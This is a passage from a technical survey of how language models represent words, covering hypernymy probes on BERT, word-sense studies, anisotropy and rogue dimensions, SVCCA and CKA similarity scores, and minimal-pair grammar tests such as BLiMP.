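On the original 18 questions, BERT got every singular form right. On the larger set, it got both the singular and plural forms right for only 36.6 percent of the nouns, fewer than word2vec and about as many as GloVe, which got 35.2 percent. It preferred "trees" as the completion of "cars are". Compared with giving BERT only the noun and the blank, adding "is a" raised its score by 37 points, while adding "are" raised it by only about four. BERT's success on singular questions therefore depends heavily on the wording. When the exact phrase "[noun] is a [category]" occurred in Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, BERT was right 78 percent of the time. Ravichander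 and colleagues suspect that BERT partly retrieves sentences it was trained on.

They also trained a probe on pairs of vectors from real sentences to predict whether a broader word w₂ is a hypernym of a narrower word w₁. Half the pairs were positive. The input concatenated w₁, w₂, their difference w₂ − w₁ and their element-by-element product. None of the narrower words in the test had appeared in training. When the broader words had, the probe scored 92.8 percent with BERT and 62.5 percent with the best static vectors. When the broader words were new too, the scores were 58.5 and 58.2 percent.

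The probe had apparently learned which vectors belong under each category in its training data, not a general relation that it could apply to a new category. BERT's vectors made it easy to extend the known categories to new members.

According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) had more success with WordNet's hierarchy as a whole. They used about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors to accurately predict how deep a word is in the hierarchy and how far apart two words are. But neither quantity is the same as hypernymy. A robin and a sparrow are close together in the hierarchy, for example, but neither is a kind of the other.

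### Word sense in large language models

Later language models can disambiguate words when asked directly. *Inspicio* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Meconi and colleagues in which the best models, such as GPT-4o, came close to specialized supervised systems but remained behind expert annotators. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well current models do. The evaluation also tested the models' answers instead of their vectors, and a model's answers can differ from what its vectors encode.

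Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, traced ambiguous words through GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's different senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. By copying activations from one run into another, they found that the small differences remaining in late layers determine the output. A model can therefore still distinguish two senses whose late-layer vectors are close together.

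*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern with a linear probe on Gemma-12B. Accuracy on the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor dropped in the middle layers and then partly recovered, without exceeding that of the early layers. The two results may differ because distances between occurrences of the same word depend only on context, whereas a probe that chooses among 1,000 senses of many words can score well by identifying the word and giving its most frequent sense. Li and Subramani found that word identity becomes harder to decode with depth in many models, which could explain part of the drop. Probes of these models need a most-frequent-sense baseline as much as probes of ELMo did.

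Few individual neurons distinguish between a word's senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) counted the neurons in the fully connected part of each layer that had strongly different activations for different senses of a word. In the 12-layer models it tested, they made up less than 1 percent of the neurons at every layer. Probes on these neurons identified the sense with more than 90 percent accuracy, while probes on neurons that barely responded to sense scored near chance.

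## Geometry and similarity measured without a trained probe

Nearest-neighbor disambiguation compares two vectors by their cosine, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated words. In the last layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 successor to GPT, two random words have a cosine of about 0.9, so a cosine of 0.9 between two occurrences of "bank" does not show that they are especially similar. Researchers therefore studied how a layer's vectors are spread through the space. They also developed scores for comparing whole layers and networks without training a probe.

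### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the mean cosine between the vectors of random words:

A = (1/n) Σ cos(x, y), summed over n random pairs of vectors x and y from the same layer

A is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone.

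A component shared by every vector in a layer is enough to produce high cosine similarity between unrelated words. Suppose each vector is the sum of a fixed vector c of length 3 and a random vector of length 1 that differs for each word. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to c, so the dot product of two words' vectors is about 3² = 9, and each vector's squared length is about 3² + 1² = 10. Their cosine is therefore about 9/10 = 0.9, although they share only c. Subtracting the mean of all the vectors removes c, and the cosine falls to about 0.

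Ethayarajh ran sentences from similarity benchmarks through ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. Only ELMo's context-free input layer had a mean cosine near 0. In GPT-2, the mean was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in ELMo and BERT too, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a much higher mean cosine than its last.

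### Self-similarity and its baseline

To find out how much context changes a word's vector, Ethayarajh calculated the word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in n different sentences:

SelfSim(w) = Σ cos(hⱼ, hₖ) / (n² − n), summed over all j ≠ k

where hⱼ is the vector of w in sentence j. If context had no effect, the result would be 1. A value of 0.95 suggests that context has little effect if random words have a mean cosine of 0. If random words average 0.99, the same value means that occurrences of one word are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the mean cosine of random words in the same layer.

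The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few senses. So the variety of a word's contexts seems to affect its self-similarity more than its number of senses does, even if some ambiguous words form clear sense clusters.

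Subtracting the baseline from the cosine gives a different result from removing the shared component from the vectors. Suppose the random part in the earlier example consists of a word component of length 0.8 and a context component of length 0.6, so that its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Two occurrences of the same word share c and the word component, so their cosine is (9 + 0.64)/10 = 0.964. Subtracting the baseline of 0.9 leaves 0.064, whereas their cosine without c would be 0.64. In this model, the adjusted value always equals 1 − A times the self-similarity without c, so it approaches 0 as A approaches 1, even if context has no more effect than before. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 − A would correct this.

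Ethayarajh also reported that, in every layer of all three models, a static vector explained on average less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. This conflicts with the self-similarity results. In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so a single static vector would explain all the variance. The low figure would make sense if the calculation first subtracted each word's mean vector, which the paper's formula doesn't do. It would then show that the differences between a word's occurrences are spread over many directions. That would be evidence against a small, fixed set of sense vectors, but it wouldn't show that static vectors are poor replacements. Ethayarajh's own static vectors, built from BERT's first layer, scored .315 on a benchmark of human similarity ratings, compared with .194 for GloVe.

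### A few dimensions that dominate the cosine

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), for each dimension i. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) uses this to calculate how much each dimension contributes to anisotropy. The paper uses 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia and four Transformers with 768 dimensions: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with an improved training procedure) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in varying orders).

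The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each model, with two kinds of static vector for comparison. The last column is the squared correlation between the pairs' cosines before and after removing the dimension that contributes most. A value of 1 would mean the other dimensions fully account for the differences between pairs.

| Vectors | Mean cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Squared correlation without it |
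|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | .885 | 76.3% | .819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | .506 | 88.4% | .046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | .745 | 66.3% | .566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | .981 | 99.6% | .124 |
| word2vec | .130 | 3.1% | .998 |
| GloVe | .104 | 10.5% | .987 |

Removing one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer 11 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. In GPT-2's last layer, removing one dimension has a modest effect, but removing three lowers the squared correlation between similarities before and after removal to .232. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dimensions "rogue dimensions" and find that they have means far from zero, high variance, or both. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

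When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most in each layer, the mean cosine never exceeded 0.25. They then repeated Ethayarajh's self-similarity experiment and found that occurrences of the same word stayed clearly more similar than random words in every layer. They concluded that the upper layers retain information about word identity and that the earlier result came from a few dimensions. The simple model above predicts this reversal because removing those dimensions lowers A.

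The dimensions that dominate the cosine are also a poor guide to how the model uses the vector. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing a dominant dimension barely changed them. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant dimensions take distinctive values for periods or for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had a mean cosine above .99, compared with .623 for pairs of tokens in other positions.

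### Correcting the vectors

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean vector. This works in the example with the shared component c, but it leaves each dimension's variance unchanged, so a dimension that varies widely can still dominate. Standardization also divides by the standard deviation, replacing each value xᵢ with (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. All-but-the-top subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks limits the effect of any extreme value.

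Timkey and van Schijndel tested these remedies on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and measured how well the cosine similarities agreed with the ratings. Standardization worked best and improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest dimensions have especially high variance.

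After standardization, the upper layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. A few dominant dimensions may therefore have caused part of the drop in agreement that Vulić and colleagues found in BERT's upper layers. Dominant dimensions affect a trained linear probe less because it can give a large dimension a small weight and cancel its mean with the offset b.

### Proposed causes

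In a 2019 study of text generation models, Gao and colleagues proposed that training pushes the output vectors of rare words together. A language model predicts a word by comparing its final vector h with an output vector w for every word in the vocabulary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, where p is the word's predicted probability and y is 1 if the word is correct and 0 otherwise. Training moves w in the opposite direction. For a rare word, y is almost always 0, so nearly every step pushes w slightly away from the current h. Rare words are all pushed away from the same vectors, so they drift in a common direction and end up close together. Gao and colleagues also added a penalty on cosine similarity during training, which improved translation.

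Later work found anisotropy where the rare-word explanation should not apply. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports it in models that build words from characters, in Transformers trained on data other than text, and in untrained Transformer layers. It suggests that self-attention itself may be responsible. An attention head needs large differences between its query–key products to focus on a few tokens, and vectors with a strong common component may help produce those differences. The paper acknowledges that its experiments on untrained layers can't show what happens during training. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) again concludes that the effect does not depend on the loss from rare words.

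Neither explanation accounts for why the shared component should lie along one to three coordinates. Rotating all the vectors, and the weights applied to them, would leave the predictions and the loss unchanged, so the loss does not favor any coordinate. Layer normalization treats coordinates differently because it multiplies each one by its own learned factor. Timkey and van Schijndel cite research from 2021 that attributes much of the problem to these factors, and they also cite work on the vectors that encode position. Several causes may contribute to the same high mean cosine.

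### Does anisotropy harm the model?

Anisotropy makes cosine similarity less informative, but researchers disagree about whether it makes a model worse at its task. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes degenerate text, in which a model repeats itself, to anisotropy. The paper proposes a training method that pushes token vectors apart and a new way of choosing each word, and reports better text on three benchmarks in two languages. Because the proposal changes both the vectors and how words are chosen, the improvement doesn't prove that anisotropy caused the repetition.

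*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) instead attributes the same problem to repetition in the training data and argues that several earlier remedies work because they penalize repetition. Blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced degenerate text, though it may make the model's word predictions worse.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dimensions behind the high cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' final predictions, which is evidence against anisotropy doing strong general harm. Ethayarajh also noted that contextual vectors had improved many language systems despite being highly anisotropic. But removing a dimension from a trained model can't show whether the model would have learned better without it. The translation results of Gao and colleagues suggest that it might have, at least in some settings.

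### SVCCA and CKA

Researchers can't use cosines to compare vectors from two different networks directly, because dimension 5 of BERT has no particular connection with dimension 5 of GPT-2. They run both networks on the same n words and store the first network's vectors in a matrix X, with n rows and p₁ columns, one for each dimension. The second network's vectors go in a matrix Y with n rows and p₂ columns. They center each column by subtracting its mean, then calculate a score for how similar the two matrices are.

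Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed a method with two steps. The first is a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which each set of vectors varies most. The researcher keeps enough of these to account for 99 percent of the variance, on the assumption that most of the rest is noise. The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weights a and b that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the resulting correlations:

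SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m

where m is the smaller number of directions kept. Multiplying the vectors by any invertible matrix leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. This seems reasonable, because the next layer of the network could undo such a change by adjusting its own weights. SVCCA has the same property as long as the change doesn't affect which directions the first step keeps.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that this discards too much. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear version is

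CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The same number is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is treated as one long list of numbers. Each of these matrices contains the dot products between every pair of words in one network, so CKA measures whether the two networks treat the same words as similar. It doesn't change if the vectors are rotated or all scaled by the same factor, but it does change if only some directions are stretched.

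For example, let X have two centered, uncorrelated columns x₁ and x₂ of length 1, and let Y have columns 3x₁ and x₂. Each column of Y is perfectly correlated with one column of X, so both canonical correlations are 1. The first column has only 90 percent of the variance in Y, so SVCCA keeps both columns and also gives 1. For CKA, XᵀX has diagonal entries 1 and 1, YᵀY has 9 and 1, and YᵀX has 3 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore (9 + 1)/(√2 · √82) = 10/12.81, or about 0.78. It is lower because scaling x₁ makes differences in that column matter more to the distances between words. Neither SVCCA nor CKA reliably measures similarity if the networks' vectors have a strongly nonlinear relationship.

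Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity scores on ten image networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same position. Linear CKA matched 99.3 percent of the layers correctly, compared with 9.9 percent for SVCCA. But on Transformers trained for translation, all the scores did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was among those that did slightly better. CKA's large advantage on image networks therefore doesn't establish a similar advantage for language models.

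### A language model during training

These scores need no labels for the words being compared, so researchers can calculate them many times during training with little compute. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer LSTM language model through 50 passes over 227 million words of Wikipedia. They also trained separate LSTM taggers to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic tag, or its topic, defined as the article it came from. They took increasing similarity between the language model's vectors and those of a part-of-speech tagger as a sign that the language model was learning about parts of speech.

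For an upper reference point, they compared two language models with different starting weights. The SVCCA score was only about 0.64, so a score of 0.5 between a language model and a tagger would be high. For a lower reference point, they trained taggers on shuffled labels. These taggers were still somewhat similar to the language model, probably because all the networks processed the same text.

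At the LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech, and this similarity appeared early. Its similarity to the topic tagger grew more slowly and stayed below its similarity to the tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns local categories before topics. But when the taggers labeled the current word instead of predicting the next word's label, the tagger for broad parts of speech was no longer consistently the most similar.

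Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes at points throughout the language model's training. The probes' accuracy stayed fairly stable while the model changed substantially, so Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying learning dynamics. But accuracy may have stayed stable because the tags were already decodable. Zhang and Bowman could decode parts of speech even from an untrained LSTM. SVCCA can show that a network reorganizes its vectors even if the amount of decodable information stays the same.

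### One architecture with three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared training objectives more strictly than most earlier probing studies. They trained the same six-layer Transformer three times on the same English sentences: as a translation encoder, as a left-to-right language model and as a masked language model. They compared the resulting vectors with projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to correlations along directions that account for more of the original vectors.

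Changing the objective made a much larger difference than changing the starting weights. The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because both use context from both sides and both need information about the current word, to translate or restore it. The left-to-right model needs to predict the next word instead.

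To see what was changing, Voita and colleagues grouped the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information each vector's cluster gave about its token. This information fell steadily with depth in the left-to-right model and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. They describe this as a stage of encoding context followed by a stage of reconstructing the token.

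A second test supported this account. For 1,000 occurrences each of 100 words, they found the closest vectors in the same layer and checked which properties these shared with the original occurrence. In the left-to-right model, the closest vectors first shared more of the grammatical structure to the left of the word. In higher layers, they shared less of it and more of the structure expected to follow. This may explain why phrase labels were easiest to decode from a middle layer of the language model that Blevins and colleagues tested.

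Voita and colleagues also blocked attention to one token at a time and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the left-to-right model. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10 percent of the input tokens during training. Rare tokens had no such influence in the lower layers of masked models, probably because these models already learn from altered input.

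### Different models and fine-tuning

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, extended the comparison to published versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. They used CKA and CCA to compare whole layers. To compare individual neurons (single dimensions of a layer), they matched each neuron with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other layer, then averaged these correlations.

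Different models had fairly similar layers but quite different individual neurons, so they apparently encode much of the same information along different combinations of dimensions. Lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones, perhaps because they are closer to the same input words. Layers at the same relative depth also tended to be similar, although XLNet's lower layers were more like BERT's higher ones.

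Models in the same family were the most similar. The cause is uncertain because they usually shared training data, architecture and objective. Even with random weights, models in the same family were more similar to each other than to models in other families, so some of the similarity doesn't come from training. A Transformer version of ELMo was closer to GPT than to BERT or XLNet, which suggests that the training objective matters too.

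Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four language tasks. CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest in the top layers, so fine-tuning had changed those most. High similarity in the lower layers did not prove that they could stay unchanged without much loss, so the researchers also froze them and fine-tuned only the rest, which gave performance comparable to full fine-tuning.

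### When CKA is unreliable

CKA remains in wide use. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most popular ways to compare networks. But its value depends on the number of examples. Suppose X and Y contain independent random features, each with p dimensions and equal variances. The squared entries of YᵀX then add up to about p²n, while the denominator is about pn(n + p), so

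CKA ≈ p/(n + p)

With 768 dimensions and 768 words, two unrelated networks would have a CKA score of about 0.5. With 76,800 words, the score would be about 0.01. The bias is smaller if the vectors vary mainly in a few directions, but it can still make unrelated networks look alike when there are few words. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and the 2025 survey lists an unbiased version of CKA. CCA has a similar problem because invertible linear changes don't affect it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property is the same for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as examples.

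CKA weights each direction by its variance, so a rogue dimension can dominate the score no matter how many words are used. Suppose 767 uncorrelated dimensions have a variance of 1 and one more has a standard deviation of 30. That dimension contributes 900² = 810,000 to the squared size of the covariance matrix, while the others contribute 767 in total. If both networks have such a dimension, CKA is roughly the squared correlation between those two dimensions. Two models could therefore score as highly similar mainly because each has a dimension that takes unusual values at periods. This could affect the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, which include GPT-2 and XLNet. Their CCA scores also showed similarity across models, though less of it, so the finding doesn't depend on CKA alone.

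A newer variant of CKA counts only pairs of examples that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both networks. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning, gives formulas for this variant and for standard CKA. Counting only neighbors makes the score depend more on local structure, but the researcher has to choose how many neighbors to include.

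### Similarity and decodability

A similarity score covers everything that varies in the vectors, including properties nobody has thought to label. It can show that fine-tuning changed the top layers, or that two models organize words alike, whereas a probe would measure only the effect on one chosen property. It doesn't show what information is shared or changed, and a high score can hide an important difference.

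Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated features of equal variance, and x₂ records whether a noun is singular or plural. One network has the features 10x₁ and x₂, and the other has 10x₁ and x₃. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or almost 1. SVCCA also gives 1, because x₁ accounts for just over 99 percent of the variance in each network and SVCCA's first step discards the other feature. Yet a linear probe could predict the noun's number perfectly from the first network and only at chance from the second.

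Conversely, probes may predict grammatical number equally well from two networks even though the networks' similarity is low, because most of what their vectors encode is different. Wu and colleagues suggest combining the methods by first finding similar parts of different models and then probing those parts for shared linguistic properties.

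## Behavioural tests of grammar and psycholinguistic diagnostics

A language model's own predictions are evidence of what it has learned, and a researcher can examine them without training a probe. A minimal-pair test checks whether the model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, the verb has to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer. The model passes if

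P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

A model that made every verb agree with the nearest noun would fail, and guessing would succeed half the time.

A probe for number, like those of Giulianelli and colleagues, would show only whether "plural" is decodable from the hidden state after "cabinet". The minimal pair tests which verb the model chooses, but it doesn't show what information led to that choice. The model might have tracked the number of the subject, or "keys" and "are" might just occur together often in its training text. When the model chooses the wrong verb, the hidden state may still contain the right number.

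### Agreement across intervening nouns

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and kept 90 percent of them for testing. Their main network was an LSTM with 50 hidden units, trained specifically to predict the number of the next verb. It was wrong only 0.83 percent of the time, but most of the sentences were easy, since a version that received only the sequence of common nouns was wrong just 4.2 percent of the time. Attractors such as "cabinet" made the task harder, and with four of them the main network's error rate was 17.6 percent.

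A language model of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, had an error rate of 6.78 percent overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues also tested a published language model with almost 2,000 times as many weights. On the same sentences with one attractor, the larger model had an error rate of 28.5 percent and the smaller model 32.6 percent. They concluded that a network does not learn agreement from language modeling alone. They compared the networks with one another and with simple rules, but gave no human scores for these sentences.

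*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) challenged this conclusion with a stricter test. A model can use meaning to find the subject of a sentence without analysing its structure. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", an example from *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), it could rely on the fact that dogs bark and parks don't. Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine such versions of each sentence.

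They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in four languages, sampling 90 million words for each. The table gives the average percent accuracy of the five best models. The 5-gram baseline predicts a word from the frequencies of sequences of up to five words.

| Language | Original sentences | 5-gram, original | 5-gram, nonsense | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
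| English | 41 | 63.4 | 43.4 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Italian | 119 | 63.9 | 52.8 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers got 94.5 percent of the original sentences and 88.4 percent of the nonsense ones right, so the LSTMs were less than three points behind them on both. The lower English scores are less certain because each original sentence counts for 2.4 points. Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English model on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, where it did much better than the earlier language models and came close to the network trained specifically for agreement. The earlier failure was therefore due to the particular models tested, not to language modeling in general.

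### Templates for rarer constructions

Difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated sentences from templates for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. The templates also let them balance singular and plural nouns. Besides agreement, they tested reflexive pronouns, as in "The manager that the architects like doubted himself" (not "themselves"), and negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negation. "No students have ever lived here" is acceptable, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not.

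The second pair differs at its first word, before the model has reached "ever", so comparing the probabilities of one word can't work. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences, using the sum

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

They describe the dataset as about 350,000 pairs, but this seems to be the number of sentences. Their totals for agreement and reflexives add up to 304,600, exactly twice the number of pairs that Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, counted in the same conditions.

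Marvin and Linzen tested three models trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia: a 5-gram model, an LSTM language model, and an LSTM trained on both language modeling and supertagging. They also asked people online to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The table gives percent accuracies for selected conditions and includes Goldberg's results for BERT-base.

| Condition | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | BERT-base | People |
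|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple | 79 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Agreement, across a prepositional phrase | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 | 85 |
| Agreement, across an object relative clause | 50 | 50 | 57 | 89 | 85 |
| Agreement, inside an object relative clause | 50 | 84 | 89 | 95 | 78 |
| Reflexive, simple | 50 | 83 | 86 | 94 | 96 |
| Reflexive, across a relative clause | 50 | 55 | 56 | 80 | 87 |
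| Polarity item, simple | 6 | 40 | 48 | not tested | 98 |
| Polarity item, across a relative clause | 60 | 41 | 73 | not tested | 81 |

The LSTM did well when the subject was next to the verb but was close to guessing when most types of phrases and clauses separated them. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were harder than those of Gulordava and colleagues. The way Marvin and Linzen trained the network probably mattered too. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports an LSTM language model that averaged 87 percent on the agreement conditions, compared with 71 for theirs, and 86 percent on the polarity items, compared with 41.

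### BERT on the same sentences

BERT doesn't predict words from left to right, so Goldberg gave it the complete sentence with the verb masked and compared its scores for the two verb forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, both sizes of BERT were right 96 to 97 percent of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On 383 English nonsense pairs, BERT-base got 83 percent and BERT-large 80. The larger model was also worse in several of the template conditions.

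Goldberg warned that these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because BERT uses the words after the verb and its training text was larger and included books. BERT could choose only between forms that are single tokens in its vocabulary, so Goldberg dropped verbs that it splits into pieces. He also dropped "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences, because a noun after the verb can reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are heirlooms". The polarity items were unsuitable because their pairs differ in two positions.

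Some of these omissions probably helped BERT. More than 23,000 of the discarded template pairs contained "swims" or "admires". In the simple agreement condition, the LSTM scored 60 percent on "swims", its worst verb, and 100 percent on "is" and "are". But BERT's 39-point lead across object relative clauses is probably too large for the missing verbs to explain. Goldberg concluded that BERT captures these regularities at least as well as LSTMs do, and probably better.

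### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. Twenty people judged a sample from each set. Individual judgments matched the intended answer 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority vote 96.4 percent. The paper tested a 5-gram model, an LSTM, GPT-2 with 774 million weights, and Transformer-XL, a left-to-right Transformer trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives accuracies in percent, with individual human judgments in the last column.

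| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Agreement of reflexives | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

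Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is acceptable, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not. Only GPT-2 was well above chance on tests of islands.

Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on different amounts of text and estimated that, if the trend continued, both would need more than 10²⁰ tokens to match people in the hardest areas. But their results show that such trends don't carry over to other models. Each doubling of the training text added 0.39 points to Transformer-XL's score on islands, so 80 times as much text would add about 2.5 points. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 80 times as much text and scored 22 points higher.

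### Cues, scoring and averages

A template can contain cues that have nothing to do with grammar. The 5-gram model should score about 50 percent on the polarity items if they are balanced, but it scored 6 percent on the simple ones. Marvin and Linzen suggest that this is because "no students" is rarer than "most students". The LSTM's 40 percent is therefore poor evidence that it hadn't learned how "ever" works. It usually gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but the difference was too small to make up for that sentence's less probable beginning.

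*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's sentences are often implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already answered the first point by arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability should still come from the grammar. This doesn't answer the second point, because a thousand pairs from one template are little evidence of how a model handles the same rule in other constructions.

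The scoring method can also change the result. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.03 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.02, but gives "numerous" a probability of 0.001 after "The cats are" and 0.0001 after "The cats is". The wrong verb has the higher probability, but multiplying the probabilities gives the correct sentence the higher score, 0.00002 against 0.000003. Comparing only the verbs avoids this, but it works only for pairs in which a single word determines which sentence is correct. Warstadt and colleagues found that the methods gave similar results on average but differed in some areas. Transformer-XL, for example, did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences.

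*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which includes BLiMP in a broader set of tests, scores sentences by log probability per token. If one sentence has a total log probability of −30 over 10 tokens and the other −32 over 11, the first has the higher total but the second has the higher average, −2.91 against −3. The total and the average can disagree whenever a model splits the differing words into unequal numbers of tokens.

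Averages can hide large differences between words. The LSTM with supertags scored 86 percent on simple reflexives, but it was always right on "himself" and "themselves" and right only 49 percent of the time on "herself". An average near 50 percent can also come from a systematic error rather than guessing. Across object relative clauses that begin with "that", the plain LSTM favored singular verbs. It was right 83 percent of the time when both subjects were singular but only 18 percent when the main subject was plural and the other singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh". GPT-2 scored 89 percent on agreement in BLiMP, but its accuracy drops by 22 points when there is an attractor.

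The best reply to these objections is to test the same rule in several ways. Warstadt and colleagues did this for clauses that begin with "what" or "that". The models mostly chose "Brett knew that" over "Brett knew what" before a complete clause, which is correct. But they failed when the clause lacked an object, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "that" is wrong. A simple preference for "that" would produce the same pattern, so success on complete clauses doesn't show that a model has learned the rule.

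### Items from experiments on people

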